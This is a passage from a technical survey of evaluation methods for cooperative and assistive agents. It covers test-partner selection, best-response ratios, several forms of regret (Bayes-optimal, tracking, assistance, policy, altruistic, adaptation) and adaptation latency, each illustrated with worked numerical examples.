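Random preference weights produce many partners who need the same kind of help, and an average over them mostly reflects how the agent does with the commonest kind. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ZSC-Eval*, choose test partners by the help they need. They generate candidates much as Yu and colleagues do, but always include the game's own score in the reward, to discourage partners from sabotaging the task. For each candidate they also train an approximate best response. They then describe each best response by a list f of how often it causes each event, and compute the similarity of every pair:

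Kᵢⱼ = fᵢ · fⱼ

The evaluator looks for the set of partners that gives this table of similarities the largest determinant, which is high when the lists point in different directions. Suppose one partner needs a helper who only cooks, with f = (1, 0), and another needs one who only serves, with f = (0, 1). The determinant is 1. If the second partner needs mostly cooking and some serving, with f = (0.8, 0.6), it falls to 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. If both need only cooking, it is 0, even if the partners themselves look very different. Wang, Zhang and colleagues then add earlier versions of the chosen partners, so that the test also covers less skilled players.

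When test partners are chosen for variety rather than to represent likely users, their mean score shows how broadly an agent can cooperate but does not estimate Z for actual users. If one of 12 partners insists on tomatoes, that preference gets 8% of the weight whether it occurs in one user in three or one in a thousand.

Returns with different partners are also hard to compare, because a good agent will still earn little with a partner who contributes little. Best-Response Proximity, or BR-Prox, divides the agent's return with each partner by the return of the best response to that partner. For one partner,

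1 − V(π, θ) / V(BR, θ) = Regret(π, θ) / V(BR, θ)

so the shortfall from 1 is the agent's regret as a share of what was achievable. This works only when the best response has a positive return. Wang, Zhang and colleagues combine the ratios with an interquartile mean, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

In the following made-up example, two agents each work with four partners.

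| Partner | Best response | Agent A | A's ratio | Agent B | B's ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 270 | 90% | 240 | 80% |
| 2 | 200 | 170 | 85% | 150 | 75% |
| 3 | 100 | 80 | 80% | 75 | 75% |
| 4 | 50 | 5 | 10% | 40 | 80% |
| Mean | 162.5 | 131.3 | 66.3% | 126.3 | 77.5% |
| Interquartile mean | | | 82.5% | | 77.5% |

Agent A has the higher mean return, but B has the higher mean ratio because scaling each partner's result gives every partner equal weight, as in the earlier example with 100 dishes and 5. The interquartile mean puts A ahead because it discards A's result with partner 4. A's interquartile mean would stay at 82.5% even if A earned nothing with that partner. Wang, Zhang and colleagues also recommend reporting the range of the middle half of the scores, but that range leaves out the worst-served quarter of partners too. An evaluator concerned about those partners should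 report the score for each one.

*JaxAHT* (2026), which presents a software library for ad hoc teamwork research, uses the same ratio but finds that a best response trained from scratch often earns less than the best achievable return. If the best achievable return is 100 and the trained best response earns only 80, an agent that earns 72 scores 90% instead of 72%. The choice of comparator therefore affects zero-shot scores as well as regret.

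Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested plain self-play and six methods designed to cooperate with strangers in a football exercise with three attackers. Plain self-play had a BR-Prox of 0.20. Of the six other methods, one scored 0.66 and the other five scored from 0.75 to 0.81, with 95% confidence intervals that all overlap. Plain self-play is inadequate here, but the results give little reason to prefer one of those five methods over another.

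### Test partners that resemble the training partners

Many evaluations use cross-play, in which an agent works with partners from separate training runs. The simplest form keeps the training method and changes only the random seed. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses it in a task where four agents must each reach a different destination. There are 24 ways to assign the destinations, and different training runs tend to settle on different ones. Agents trained by self-play scored 990.0 with copies of themselves but only 77.4 with agents from other runs. The paper's method trains the agent with partners that avoid randomly chosen situations and so learn different routes. Agents trained this way scored 982.0 with copies of themselves and 957.2 with agents from other runs.

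The gap between self-play and cross-play scores can mislead when reported on its own. In an Overcooked kitchen called Counter Circuit, an older method scored 87 with copies of itself and 83 in cross-play with unfamiliar partners, a gap of 4. Kang and colleagues' method scored 246 and 168, a much larger gap of 78, but it scored about twice as high as the older method with unfamiliar partners.

Partners from other runs of the same method may still share habits with the training partners. In Wang, Zhang and colleagues' experiments, new self-play partners were similar to those that several methods had trained with, which affected the rankings. The researchers ranked five methods by their scores with people in Counter Circuit and compared that order with the orders from simulated tests. The rank correlation was 0.10 for self-play partners, 0.60 for models that imitate people, and 1.00 for the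 partners chosen by ZSC-Eval. In a second kitchen, the correlations were 0.70, 0.90 and 0.90. With only five methods, swapping two neighbours in the order changes the correlation by 0.1, so the small differences are weak evidence, but the correlation for self-play partners in Counter Circuit is still poor.

Other work from 2026 tests agents with partners that differ more from those in training. Kang and colleagues also test with partners from other training methods, models of human players, and 40 real participants. *Theory of Mind Guided Strategy Adaptation for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) traces testing with partners from other training methods, a form of cross-play, to an earlier method called Any-Play. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2026) train agents with partners that learned to play and test them with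 partners that follow hand-written rules. The agents were meant to adapt by reading the history of play, but they often scored below random baselines.

*PopGen* (2026) uses four hand-written partners per game. In a hunting game, one chases only rabbits and another chases only stags, which it can't catch alone. Such partners are easy to understand and certainly differ from the training set, but each one counts for a quarter of the score. *ConventionPlay* (2026) combines scripted partners with partners that have learned to adapt to various subsets of those scripts. The adaptive partners represent people who adjust to the assistant. Hidden-Utility Self-Play leaves such people out because its partners are fixed. *JaxAHT* supplies a common set of scripted and trained partners for three games, and adds partners based on recordings of people for two of them. No training method was consistently best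 across its tests.

### Weak partners and easy tasks

A low return may be due to the partner rather than the assistant. An agent that moves at random is unfamiliar, but almost no assistant could cooperate with it, so adding such agents to a test lowers every score without showing which assistant is better. Dividing the return by that of the best response to the partner only partly corrects for this. The best response to a useless partner is to do the whole task alone, so a high ratio shows only that the assistant can work alone.

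The same can happen with a capable partner if the task requires little cooperation. In one popular Overcooked kitchen, each cook can make and deliver soup without the other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues found that the methods score similarly in this kitchen and that plain self-play does well. Kang and colleagues left it out of their main comparison because most methods score highly there. Differences between methods grew when Wang, Zhang and colleagues added more recipes or designed kitchens where the cooks must pass ingredients back and forth. A simple check is to pair the agent with a partner that stands still. If the score hardly changes, the test is a poor measure of cooperation.

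Wang, Zhang and colleagues split their test partners at the median skill level, and every method they tested had lower BR-Prox with the more skilled half. Training with a larger pool helped less with these partners, probably because the pools contained too few different kinds of expert. A test with mostly mediocre partners would not reveal this weakness.

The agent under test may also be unable to do the task at all, in which case its failure in a team is not evidence about its teamwork. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) therefore first gives each language model the task alone, with all the facts, and bases its teamwork score only on the tasks it solved alone. The drawback is that two models' averages may cover different tasks, with the stronger model scored on more and harder ones. The benchmark also keeps 80 of its 240 tasks private, to detect models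 that developers have tuned to the public ones.

### A good mean with a badly served group

A high mean score can hide an assistant's failure with a small share of partners. In the tomato kitchen, the assistant trained by Fictitious Co-Play averaged 343.7 points with people who preferred onions, and the one trained by Hidden-Utility Self-Play averaged 340.3. With the tomato script, they scored 15.6 and 277.9 respectively. Taken at face value, these figures give the Fictitious Co-Play assistant the higher mean whenever fewer than about 1.3% of partners insist on tomatoes, even though it is almost useless to those partners. The threshold is only illustrative, because it combines results from people and a script, and the 3.4-point difference with people who preferred onions could be due to chance.

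A mean can also hide a failure to respect preferences when most of the reward comes from finishing the task. Preferences account for half of the maximum return that Hinckeldey and colleagues list for scratching and bed bathing, but only about 29% for the other three tasks. A robot that fed every patient perfectly but earned nothing for respecting their preferences would still reach about 71% of the maximum. Hinckeldey and colleagues found the source of their gap by plotting the preference reward separately.

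Evaluators can do the same for groups of partners by reporting the mean for each preference and the number of partners included in it. A score for the worst-served partner gives stronger protection, but it is sensitive to a single unusual partner in the test set. Small groups need extra test partners. If 5% of a population wants tomatoes, a random sample of 20 partners will include none of them about 36% of the time.

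## Choosing the standard that regret is measured against

A regret figure means little until the evaluator says what it is measured against. Suppose a task has 12 blue dishes, and one slow person picks up only ten in the time allowed. They want the first six on the top shelf, then change their mind and want the last four on the bottom. The copying robot from the earlier example starts with the bottom shelf, so it gets the first and seventh dishes wrong and earns 8.

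| Comparator | Comparator's score | Robot's regret |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum score of the task | 12 | 4 |
| Best joint behaviour: the person also sorts the dishes first, which leaves time for one more | 11 | 3 |
| Best response to this person | 10 | 2 |
| Best learner that starts without knowing the preference | 8 | 0 |
| Best single shelf for the whole run, in hindsight | 6 | −2 |

The fourth row assumes that people are equally likely to start with either shelf and seldom change their minds, and that the learner also tries the bottom shelf first.

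The maximum score is the easiest comparator to obtain, because evaluators can read it from the rules. In the cooperative card game Hanabi, it is 25 points. It gives every research group the same standard, but regret measured against it includes losses that no assistant could prevent, such as those caused by an unlucky deal or a slow partner. Half of the robot's regret of 4 comes from the person's speed. Regret measured against the best response excludes that half, because the best response also has to work with the person as they are. This makes it the right comparator for measuring how much this person could gain from a better assistant. Evaluators usually have to estimate the best response's score by training, and the estimate is often too low, as *JaxAHT* found.

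### Regret that no learner can avoid

The best response knows the person's preference from the start, which a real assistant does not. Suppose half of all people want every dish on the top shelf and the other half want every dish on the bottom. Before the first dish, the robot has no way to tell them apart, so whichever shelf it tries is wrong half the time. One correction then tells it everything it needs. Its average regret against the best response is

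½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5

and no robot can do better, however long the interaction lasts. A comparator that also has to learn is the Bayes-optimal policy. It knows how common each preference is but not which one this person has, and it earns the highest average return possible with that knowledge. Against this comparator, the robot's regret is 0.

Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, show how the two figures are related:

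average regret against the best response = unavoidable regret + regret against the Bayes-optimal policy

The unavoidable part is what the Bayes-optimal policy itself loses by starting without the preference. The following examples all use ten dishes.

| Population | Robot | Average regret | Unavoidable | Avoidable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% bottom, 50% top | Copies each correction | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
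| 50% bottom, 50% top | Changes shelf only after two corrections | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 80% bottom, 20% top | Always uses the bottom shelf | 2.0 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 20% bottom, 80% top | Starts at the bottom, copies each correction | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

In the last row, the developer has misjudged the population, and the mistake adds 0.6 corrections per person. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest using regret against the Bayes-optimal policy to measure both this kind of loss and the loss from computing a policy only approximately.

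The avoidable part of regret is the better guide to the quality of a learning algorithm. The unavoidable part shows what a developer could gain by finding out the preference in advance. A setup question is worth asking if it bothers people less than half as much as a correction in the evenly divided population, or less than a fifth as much in the 80/20 population.

Unavoidable regret also depends on how people give feedback. Suppose an object could belong in any of 25 places, all equally likely. If the person moves it to the right place after an error, the best learner makes 0.96 errors on average. If the person only says "wrong", the best learner averages 12. Changing the interface could therefore reduce regret more than any change to the algorithm.

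A Bayes-optimal comparator is suitable for judging average performance, but it can be misleading for an individual. If each person in the 80/20 population had only one dish, the Bayes-optimal policy would always put it on the bottom shelf. A robot that did the same would have zero regret but fail everyone who wanted the top shelf.

The Bayes-optimal policy is also hard to compute, because the number of possible history-dependent policies grows exponentially with the horizon. The planner Ta and colleagues use for clarifying questions is a comparator of this type, and it is practical because a request has few possible meanings. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that the Bayes-optimal approach requires a known prior, meaning the probability of each possible environment before any evidence arrives. It describes an alternative, which is to judge an agent against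 the best policy in hindsight.

### When the preference changes

The best fixed policy in hindsight is the single action or rule that would have earned the most over a finished run. Regret against this policy is called external regret. Measuring it requires no knowledge of the population, and if a person always wants dishes on the same shelf, it equals regret against the best response.

Preference drift makes this comparator too weak. Suppose a person wants the first 50 dishes on the top shelf and the next 50 on the bottom. Using either shelf throughout earns 50. The copying robot, starting at the bottom, earns 98, so its external regret is −48. A robot that always used the top shelf would have an external regret of 0, even though it got half the dishes wrong.

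Tracking regret allows the comparator to change a set number of times. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give the definition for p segments:

Tracking regret = max Σ rₜ(bᵢ₍ₜ₎) − Σ rₜ(aₜ)

Here aₜ is the assistant's action at step t, rₜ is the reward function at that step, and i(t) is the segment containing step t. The comparator uses one action bᵢ throughout segment i, and the maximum is over the actions and the points where the segments begin. With two segments, the comparator earns 100 in the dish example, and the copying robot's tracking regret is 2.

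The evaluator has to choose the number of segments, p, and report it. Tracking regret with one segment is the same as external regret. With 100 segments, the comparator could follow the person's every whim or mistake, and the measured regret would reflect noise in their behaviour as well as the assistant's failure to learn.

Fixed Share is a standard method for keeping tracking regret low, and *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012) analyses it. The method gives each option a weight, lowers the weights of options that do badly, and then redistributes a small share of the total weight equally among all the options. Suppose a robot puts each dish on the shelf with more weight, and halves a shelf's weight whenever that shelf is wrong. After 50 dishes that belong on the top shelf, it would take about 50 errors to switch to the bottom. If it also redistributes 1% of the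 weight after each dish, it switches after seven errors. Known bounds on tracking regret grow roughly with √(Tp), so quadrupling the number of changes roughly doubles the bound.

Some preferences drift gradually, and a count of changes does not describe them well. Roy, Capponi and Goyal (2026), in *PREFER*, study personalised summaries of product reviews, where θ is a set of weights for features such as durability and price. They measure drift by the path variation:

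V = Σ |wₜ − wₜ₋₁|, summed over features and rounds

When a user's weights move from 60% durability and 40% price to the reverse, V increases by 0.4, whether the move takes one round or 50. If V is 0, the preference is fixed. The regret bound in the paper applies to a loss calculated from users' ratings, so it doesn't guarantee that the summaries are close to the best possible.

Dynamic regret is regret against a comparator that can change every round. *Enhancing Bandit Algorithms with LLMs for Time-varying User Preferences in Streaming Recommendations* (2026) gives a bound that grows as P^(1/3) · T^(2/3), where P measures the total drift. Eight times as much drift doubles the bound. The analysis divides time into epochs, and the same increase in drift cuts the best epoch length to a quarter because older evidence goes out of date sooner.

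An assistant also has to detect when something has changed. *PEARL* (2026) keeps a running average of each user's prediction errors, with a smoothing factor β. The paper bounds the delay in detecting a shift by log 0.5 / log β, rounded up. The bound is 7 interactions when β = 0.9 and 69 when β = 0.99. A higher β smooths out more noise but leaves the assistant using an outdated estimate for longer.

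Dynamic regret can be high because a learner learns slowly or because it is limited in how far it can move. Patel (2026), in *When Is Tracking Affordable?*, limits the total distance S that a learner may move over the whole run, while the comparator alternates between two extreme settings and travels a total distance P. The learner knows the pattern in advance. In simulation, a nearly optimal learner with this limit had a regret of about ½ · (1 − S/P), as a share of the largest possible regret. When it could move half as far as the comparator, that share was a quarter. An assistant has the same limit if people won't tolerate it changing its habits every day, which they may not. An evaluator can distinguish slow learning from limited movement by giving the comparator the same movement limit as the assistant.

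### Assistance regret: comparing with a better pair

The comparators so far replace the assistant and leave the person as they are. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues replace both. In their game, a person and an assistant interact for T rounds, each with three steps:

1. The person finds out what they want this time, θ⁽ᵗ⁾, and takes an action.
2. The assistant sees the action but not θ⁽ᵗ⁾, and responds.
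3. Both receive the same reward, between 0 and 1.

The preference can differ from round to round, like a choice of drink. A human policy π_H gives an action for each preference, and an assistant policy π_A gives a response to each human action. Assistance regret is

α · max Σ r(π_H, π_A; θ⁽ᵗ⁾) − reward actually earned

where the sum is over rounds and the maximum is over all pairs of fixed policies. The factor α can be at most 1, and the first examples below use 1.

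Suppose a person wants tea in 50 rounds and coffee in another 50, and in each round can either ring a bell or knock. The pair scores 1 point each time the assistant brings the right drink. The person always rings and the assistant always brings tea, so they score 50. No assistant could score more with a person who always rings, so regret against the best response is 0. But if the person rang for tea and knocked for coffee, the pair could score 100, so their assistance regret is 50.

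The opposite code would work just as well, so the value of ringing for tea depends on what the assistant takes a ring to mean. The comparator therefore has to be a pair of policies. If the person and the assistant adopt opposite codes, every drink is wrong. The comparator also allows for the limited ways a person can express a wish. With three equally common drinks and only two signals, the best pair is right two thirds of the time, and assistance regret does not count the remaining third against either side.

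Assistance regret scores the person and the assistant as a team, because the comparator changes the person's behaviour too. It is useful for finding out whether a better convention or a short tutorial for users would help. A company that wants to know which of two assistants serves its current users better should measure regret against the best response to those users.

Finding the best pair can be very hard because the assistant's responses are hard to choose. Once the assistant's policy is fixed, the person only has to choose the action that brings the best response for each wish. For example, an assistant might have to assign trays of food to a panel of 20 buttons. It has 50 trays to choose from, each of which satisfies some of the person's possible wishes, and it needs to provide a suitable tray for as many wishes as possible. There are about 47 trillion ways to choose 20 different trays.

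Computer scientists call this the maximum coverage problem. A simple method adds trays one at a time, always choosing the one that satisfies the most additional wishes. With k buttons, each choice closes at least 1/k of the remaining gap to the best total. After k choices, the gap is at most (1 − 1/k)ᵏ of the best total, which is never more than 1/e, so the method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2%, of the best total. Feige proved in 1998 that guaranteeing any higher share is NP-hard, which most experts take to mean that no fast method can do it.

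Ananthakrishnan and colleagues show that every maximum coverage problem can be rewritten as an assistance game with the same best score, so the limit also applies to assistance games. They therefore set α to 1 − 1/e. If the best pair would earn 100, the standard is 63.2, and a team that earns 70 has a regret of −6.8. A team with no regret by this standard can still lose more than a third of the achievable reward. However, the limit applies to the hardest large games. A game with two signals and three drinks has only nine assistant policies, so an evaluator can try them all and keep α at 1.

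The paper's main result is a pair of learning algorithms, one for the person and one for the assistant, whose regret grows roughly as T^(3/4). The person's algorithm plans a policy for both but carries out only the human half. The assistant has to discover its half by trial and error, and again whenever the plan changes. Regret stays low if the person changes the plan rarely and the assistant has low tracking regret.

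If the person and the assistant agree on a code beforehand, the person can announce a new plan instead of leaving the assistant to discover it. The rate then improves to about T^(1/2), which is the best possible apart from logarithmic factors. With ten human actions, ten responses and 10,000 rounds, the person signals a change with a random string of eight actions, then spells out the assistant's new policy with ten more. Halving the regret per round takes 16 times as many rounds without the code and four times as many with it.

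These guarantees provide little information about a household with a few hundred interactions. With ten actions on each side, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the slower bound is 100 · T^(3/4). That exceeds T, the largest regret possible, until the pair has played 100 million rounds. The faster bound exceeds T until about 10,000 rounds.

The assumptions about the person are also demanding. The person has to know the reward function, remember past preferences, calculate a plan for both themselves and the assistant, and follow it between changes. In the faster version, they must also be willing to perform 18 actions in a row to send a message. The assistant needs to know less, but it must receive the reward after every round, and few real users would report it that reliably.

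The proofs also assume that the sequence of preferences is fixed before the game begins. If preferences can depend on earlier play, no pair of algorithms can keep regret low in every game. With three preferences and two human actions, an adversary can always choose a preference that the pair serves correctly at most half the time. The best pair in hindsight is right at least two thirds of the time, so regret is at least T/6.

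### When the person adapts to the assistant

Real people may stop trusting an assistant after an error, or learn to work around its habits. A best response to such a person is hard to define because their behaviour depends on which assistant they have been working with.

Suppose a person has 100 dishes and gives up on the robot if it misplaces the first one. The robot does misplace it, and the person puts away the other 99 alone. External regret changes the robot's actions but keeps the person's behaviour as it was, so the robot's regret is 1. Yet a robot that had started with the right shelf could have earned 100. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, define policy regret to capture this difference:

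Policy regret = what the best fixed policy would have earned, given the reactions to it − what the assistant earned

Here policy regret is 100. It is the better measure whenever an assistant's early behaviour affects how people treat it later.

Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no algorithm can keep policy regret low against every reactive opponent, since the first action may determine everything that follows. Low policy regret is possible if the opponent reacts only to the last m actions. The assistant can then repeat each action for a block of rounds much longer than m and judge it by its average result. If a person's reactions depend on the last five actions and each block lasts 50 rounds, at most a tenth of the rounds reflect what the assistant did in an earlier block. Repeating actions slows learning, so an algorithm whose ordinary regret grows as T^(1/2) has policy regret that grows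 as T^(2/3).

*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) applies the same idea to whole episodes. The other player's behaviour settles once the learner has used one policy for m episodes, and the comparator is judged by the reward it would earn after that behaviour has settled. In a trial with people, each version of an assistant would similarly need enough time for its users to get used to it.

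External and policy regret can rank two assistants in opposite orders. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a rule that depends on the last two actions. If they were the same, repeating the action earns ½ and changing it earns 1. If they were different, any action earns 0. Over 100 rounds, ignoring the first two, an assistant that never changes its action earns about 50. Its policy regret is 0, but its external regret against the other action is about 50, because that action seems to earn 1 every time. An assistant that alternates between actions earns nothing, but its external regret is 0.

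The paper's conclusion that low regret of one kind rules out low regret of the other does not follow from the rule as described. A robot that uses each action twice before changing alternates between earning 1 and 0, averages ½, and has no positive regret of either kind.

The same paper also shows that if both sides use algorithms that have low external regret and change only slightly in response to a few recent actions, policy regret is low too. External regret may therefore be an acceptable substitute for policy regret with people who adjust gradually, but it is unsafe with people who might give up after one error.

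*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) gives an example that resembles the two-user case. An assistant chooses between two actions. One type of partner cooperates as long as the assistant uses only the first action, and the other type as long as it uses only the second. Each round of cooperation is worth 2 points. After a single wrong action, the partner switches permanently to a safe option worth 1 point per round. An assistant that picks an action at random and keeps to it averages 1.5 points per round, and no strategy guarantees more with both types. Not knowing the preference therefore loses the assistant an average of half a point in every round, whereas with the forgiving people in the earlier example it led to an average of half a correction in total.

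Loftin and Oliehoek also consider partners who do not hold past actions against the assistant forever, so any action eventually yields its usual payoff if the assistant sticks with it. Even then, no algorithm can match the best fixed action with every such partner. The partner may take longer and longer to adjust, and the assistant can't tell whether an action is bad or the partner has not yet adapted to it. This happens, for example, when the partner expects the assistant to choose the action it has used most often so far. After 100 rounds of one action, the assistant would have to use another for 101 rounds before the partner changed. In a game with ten actions and a maximum payoff of 1, for any learning algorithm there is some partner who can cause it an average loss of nearly 0.32 per round.

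Further progress requires assumptions about how people adapt. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations* (Bandyopadhyay, Çelikok and Loftin, 2025) proposes two. A partner is *consistent* if their external regret is low whoever they work with. Two partners are *compatible* if together they do about as well as in some Pareto-optimal equilibrium. In an equilibrium, neither side can gain by changing only its own strategy, and the equilibrium is Pareto-optimal if no other equilibrium is better for one side and at least as good for the other.

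The paper illustrates this with an experienced and an inexperienced surgeon who operate together. If both take a balanced approach, each earns 6 points, and neither can gain by changing alone. If both are cautious, each earns 7. Suppose an AI system takes the experienced surgeon's role and the pair settles on the balanced approach. Both then have an external regret of 0, but each earns one point less per operation than if both were cautious.

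Bandyopadhyay and colleagues use *altruistic regret* to count that loss. Its comparator is the human partner's payoff in a Pareto-optimal equilibrium, or in the one worst for the partner if there are several. Altruistic regret is 1 per operation in this example. The evaluator needs to know the payoffs, but not how the partner would have reacted to every possible assistant.

Consistency alone is not enough to keep altruistic regret low. In one of the paper's games, the partner receives 4 or 2 depending on their hidden type and the AI system's action, but not on their own action. Every way of behaving therefore counts as consistent, and the partner's actions need not reveal their type. If they don't, and both types are equally common, the partner receives an average of 1 less per round than the best action would give them, no matter how many recordings of other people the AI system has studied.

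Compatible partners who aren't consistent might start with a secret handshake and stop cooperating with anyone who gets it wrong. With 11 actions and a seven-step handshake, the AI system may need the right reply to each of a million sequences. The paper's lower bound implies that with 10,000 recorded interactions, the system would still lose at least 17% of the payoff available after the handshake. That minimum loss doesn't begin to fall until there are about a million recordings.

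If partners have both properties, the AI system can imitate a member of the population for a short time and then commit to a strategy. In surgery, it would behave like a typical colleague for the first few operations, record which approaches occurred together, and then choose an approach based on that record and keep to it. The AI system can stop imitating people after this opening phase because a consistent partner will learn to respond well to a fixed strategy.

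This reduces the amount of data needed, though the amount may still be large. With three approaches to choose from, each additional step of imitation multiplies the number of recordings needed by about nine. Recordings are needed even when partners have both properties, because an AI system that has never observed the population can't know its conventions.

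## Measuring adaptation over repeated encounters

An assistant that works with the same person many times produces a learning curve, with one score for each encounter. No single number can record both where the curve starts and how it develops, but the total proposed by Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination* depends on both. They tested it in Hanabi, a card game where players see each other's cards but not their own and rely on a limited supply of hints.

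An encounter can be a game, an episode or a whole session, and the evaluator has to specify which. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) describes an agent that works out its partner's type within a single episode. If the evaluator records only one score per episode, the agent's first score already includes the effect of that learning.

### Adaptation regret

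Adaptation regret adds up the shortfall in every encounter. For T encounters with one partner, it is

R_T = T · C* − E[ C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T ]

where Cₜ is the score in encounter t and C* is an upper bound on the score with this partner. If C* is 25 and an agent scores 10, 16 and 22 in three games, its adaptation regret is 75 − 48, or 27. The first game accounts for 15 of those points, which is the agent's zero-shot shortfall.

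The same sum can be rearranged to separate the start from the learning:

R_T = T · (C* − C₁) − [ (C₂ − C₁) + … + (C_T − C₁) ]

The first part is the regret the agent would have had if it had never changed, which is 45 in the example. The second is how many points it gained by learning, which is 18.

Nekoei and colleagues give three options for C*. The first is the maximum score of the game, 25, which they use in their main results. The second is the score of the best response to the partner. The third is the partner's score when it plays with a copy of itself, which is easy to measure. Using the partner's own strategy is one possible response to the partner, so the third score is never higher than the second, and a good learner can have negative regret when the third is used.

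In a comparison of these options, the choice of C* made almost no difference to average regret per game, but differences in total regret became more noticeable when C* was the partner's score with itself. The formula explains why, since lowering C* takes the same amount off each learner's total and leaves the gap in points unchanged. Suppose two learners have total regrets of 1,000,000 and 900,000 after 100,000 games. Lowering C* from 25 to 23 takes 200,000 off both totals, so the gap of 100,000 rises from 10% to 12.5% of the larger total. A claim that one agent has "10% less regret" than another therefore depends on C*.

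Like any comparator, C* can't change the ranking of learners on a plain average over partners. It can change the ranking under the interquartile mean, because C* then helps determine which partners count as extreme. When C* is 25, any partner who is hard to play with also accounts for a large share of total regret.

### Five learners in Hanabi

Nekoei and colleagues picked one agent from each of five training methods. In independent Q-learning, the simplest, each agent learns by trial and error how many points a move is likely to lead to, and treats its partner as part of the environment. Value Decomposition Networks add the agents' separate estimates to get one for the team. Two more methods combined these with Other-Play, the technique Hu and colleagues developed to avoid arbitrary conventions. The fifth was Off-Belief Learning, then the leading method for zero-shot coordination in Hanabi,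 which trains an agent to interpret earlier moves as if the partner had chosen them at random, so the agent can't read a secret meaning into a hint.

The researchers assembled three sets of partners. Every partner had to be strong, meaning that it scored well with at least some other agent. The sets differed in diversity, which the paper defines as

D = 1 − (average score when two different partners play together) / 25

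If partners average 5 points when paired with each other, D is 0.8. Strong partners who do badly with each other must be using different conventions, so a learner can't master all the conventions by learning one.

The partners stayed fixed during the test, while the learners kept updating their weights. Nekoei and colleagues averaged each learner's score with each partner over 1,000 independent games, then over the five partners in a set.

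All five learners needed millions of games to adapt to partners from a different training method, and even with careful tuning they needed at least thousands. At half an hour per game, 20,000 games would take two people more than a year of nonstop play.

Off-Belief Learning does very well with other agents trained the same way, but it had no early advantage here. With the main set of partners, its regret was at first higher than that of independent Q-learning but later grew more slowly, and Off-Belief Learning finished with the highest score. Nekoei and colleagues also compared scores at fixed points. With the two less diverse sets, the Off-Belief agent started much lower than the independent Q-learner and was still behind after 20,000 games. With the most diverse set, the two agents started level, the independent Q-learner was ahead after 20,000 games, and the Off-Belief agent overtook it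 only at around 200,000.

Other-Play did not help either. Both simpler methods did better without it.

These results compare starting points more than learning methods, because every learner updated its weights by independent Q-learning during the test, whatever its original training. Update settings, such as the learning rate and the amount of past play kept in memory, had a large effect on regret. Adaptation regret therefore depends on both the agent and the way it is updated. The evidence is also thin in places, with one agent per method and five partners per set. The main set included an Off-Belief partner, which the paper gives as a reason for the Off-Belief learner's high final score. Using the interquartile mean instead of the plain average did not change the order of the learners, but it widened independent Q-learning's lead over Off-Belief Learning in total regret.

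### Equal totals from different curves

Suppose three agents each play 22 games with the same partner, and C* is 25. Agent A scores 20 every time. Agent B scores 5 in the first game, improves by 2 points per game until it reaches 25, and stays there. Agent C has B's scores in reverse order.

| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First score | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| Score in game 6, after five encounters | 20 | 15 | 25 |
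| Final score (mean of the last five games) | 20 | 25 | 9 |
| Start of the first run of three games at 20 or more | Game 1 | Game 9 | Game 1 |
| Adaptation regret | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Adaptation regret doesn't depend on the order of the scores, so an agent that learns can have the same regret as one that deteriorates. A and B also tie only at 22 games. After five games, A's regret is 25 and B's is 80, and after 44 they would be 220 and 110.

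Nekoei and colleagues warn that a very low or very high first score can dominate total regret. Suppose one agent scores 20 in each of 100 games and learns nothing, while another climbs steadily from 4 to 22. Their regrets are 500 and 1,200. In the rearranged formula, the second agent's first score implies a shortfall of 2,100 points over the 100 games, of which it recovers 900 by improving. The first agent's implied shortfall is 500, and it recovers none. The first agent has the lower regret, so it ranks higher. That ranking is right if only those 100 games matter, but it is a poor guide to which agent can learn.

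An evaluator should therefore report at least the first four rows of the table alongside the total. The first score describes the cold start. The score after k encounters is most useful if k is close to the number a typical user will have, and the evaluator should choose k before seeing the results. The final score should be an average over several encounters, since one lucky deal can change the result of a single game. The evaluator should also report the best response's score beside it, because an agent that levels off at 20 has learned everything available if 20 is the highest possible score with this partner.

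Jing and colleagues summarise the change over a run as *adaptation gain*, the mean of the last 20 episodes minus the mean of the first 20. With windows of five games, A's gain is 0, B's is 16 and C's is −16. A gain of 0 can mean that an agent can't learn or that it had nothing left to learn, so interpreting the gain also requires the first score and the best response's score.

### Time to a sustained standard, and skills lost on the way

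The fourth row of the table is a form of *adaptation latency*. Qian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions*, define it for language-model agents that keep memories and learned skills for each user. Something changes, such as the format that an online tool expects, and the evaluator marks each later task affected by the change as a pass (z = 1) or a fail (z = 0). Then

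latency = the smallest r for which zᵣ = zᵣ₊₁ = … = zᵣ₊ₘ₋₁ = 1

The latency is the position of the first task in the first run of m consecutive passes. If no such run occurs in T tasks, the latency is T + 1 or infinity. The definition also applies when the change is a new partner, as long as the evaluator sets a pass mark for each encounter.

Measured latency depends heavily on m. Suppose an agent's first ten results are fail, pass, fail, pass, pass, fail, pass, pass, pass, pass. Its latency is 2 if m is 1, 4 if m is 2, and 7 if m is 3 or 4. If m is 5, it has not yet reached the standard. A small m also makes it easier to get a good latency by luck. With m = 3, an agent that is right 80% of the time and never learns has a 51% chance of getting the best possible latency by passing its first three tasks. With m = 10, that chance falls to 11%, but the test needs many more encounters. Qian and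 colleagues ask evaluators to report both m and T.

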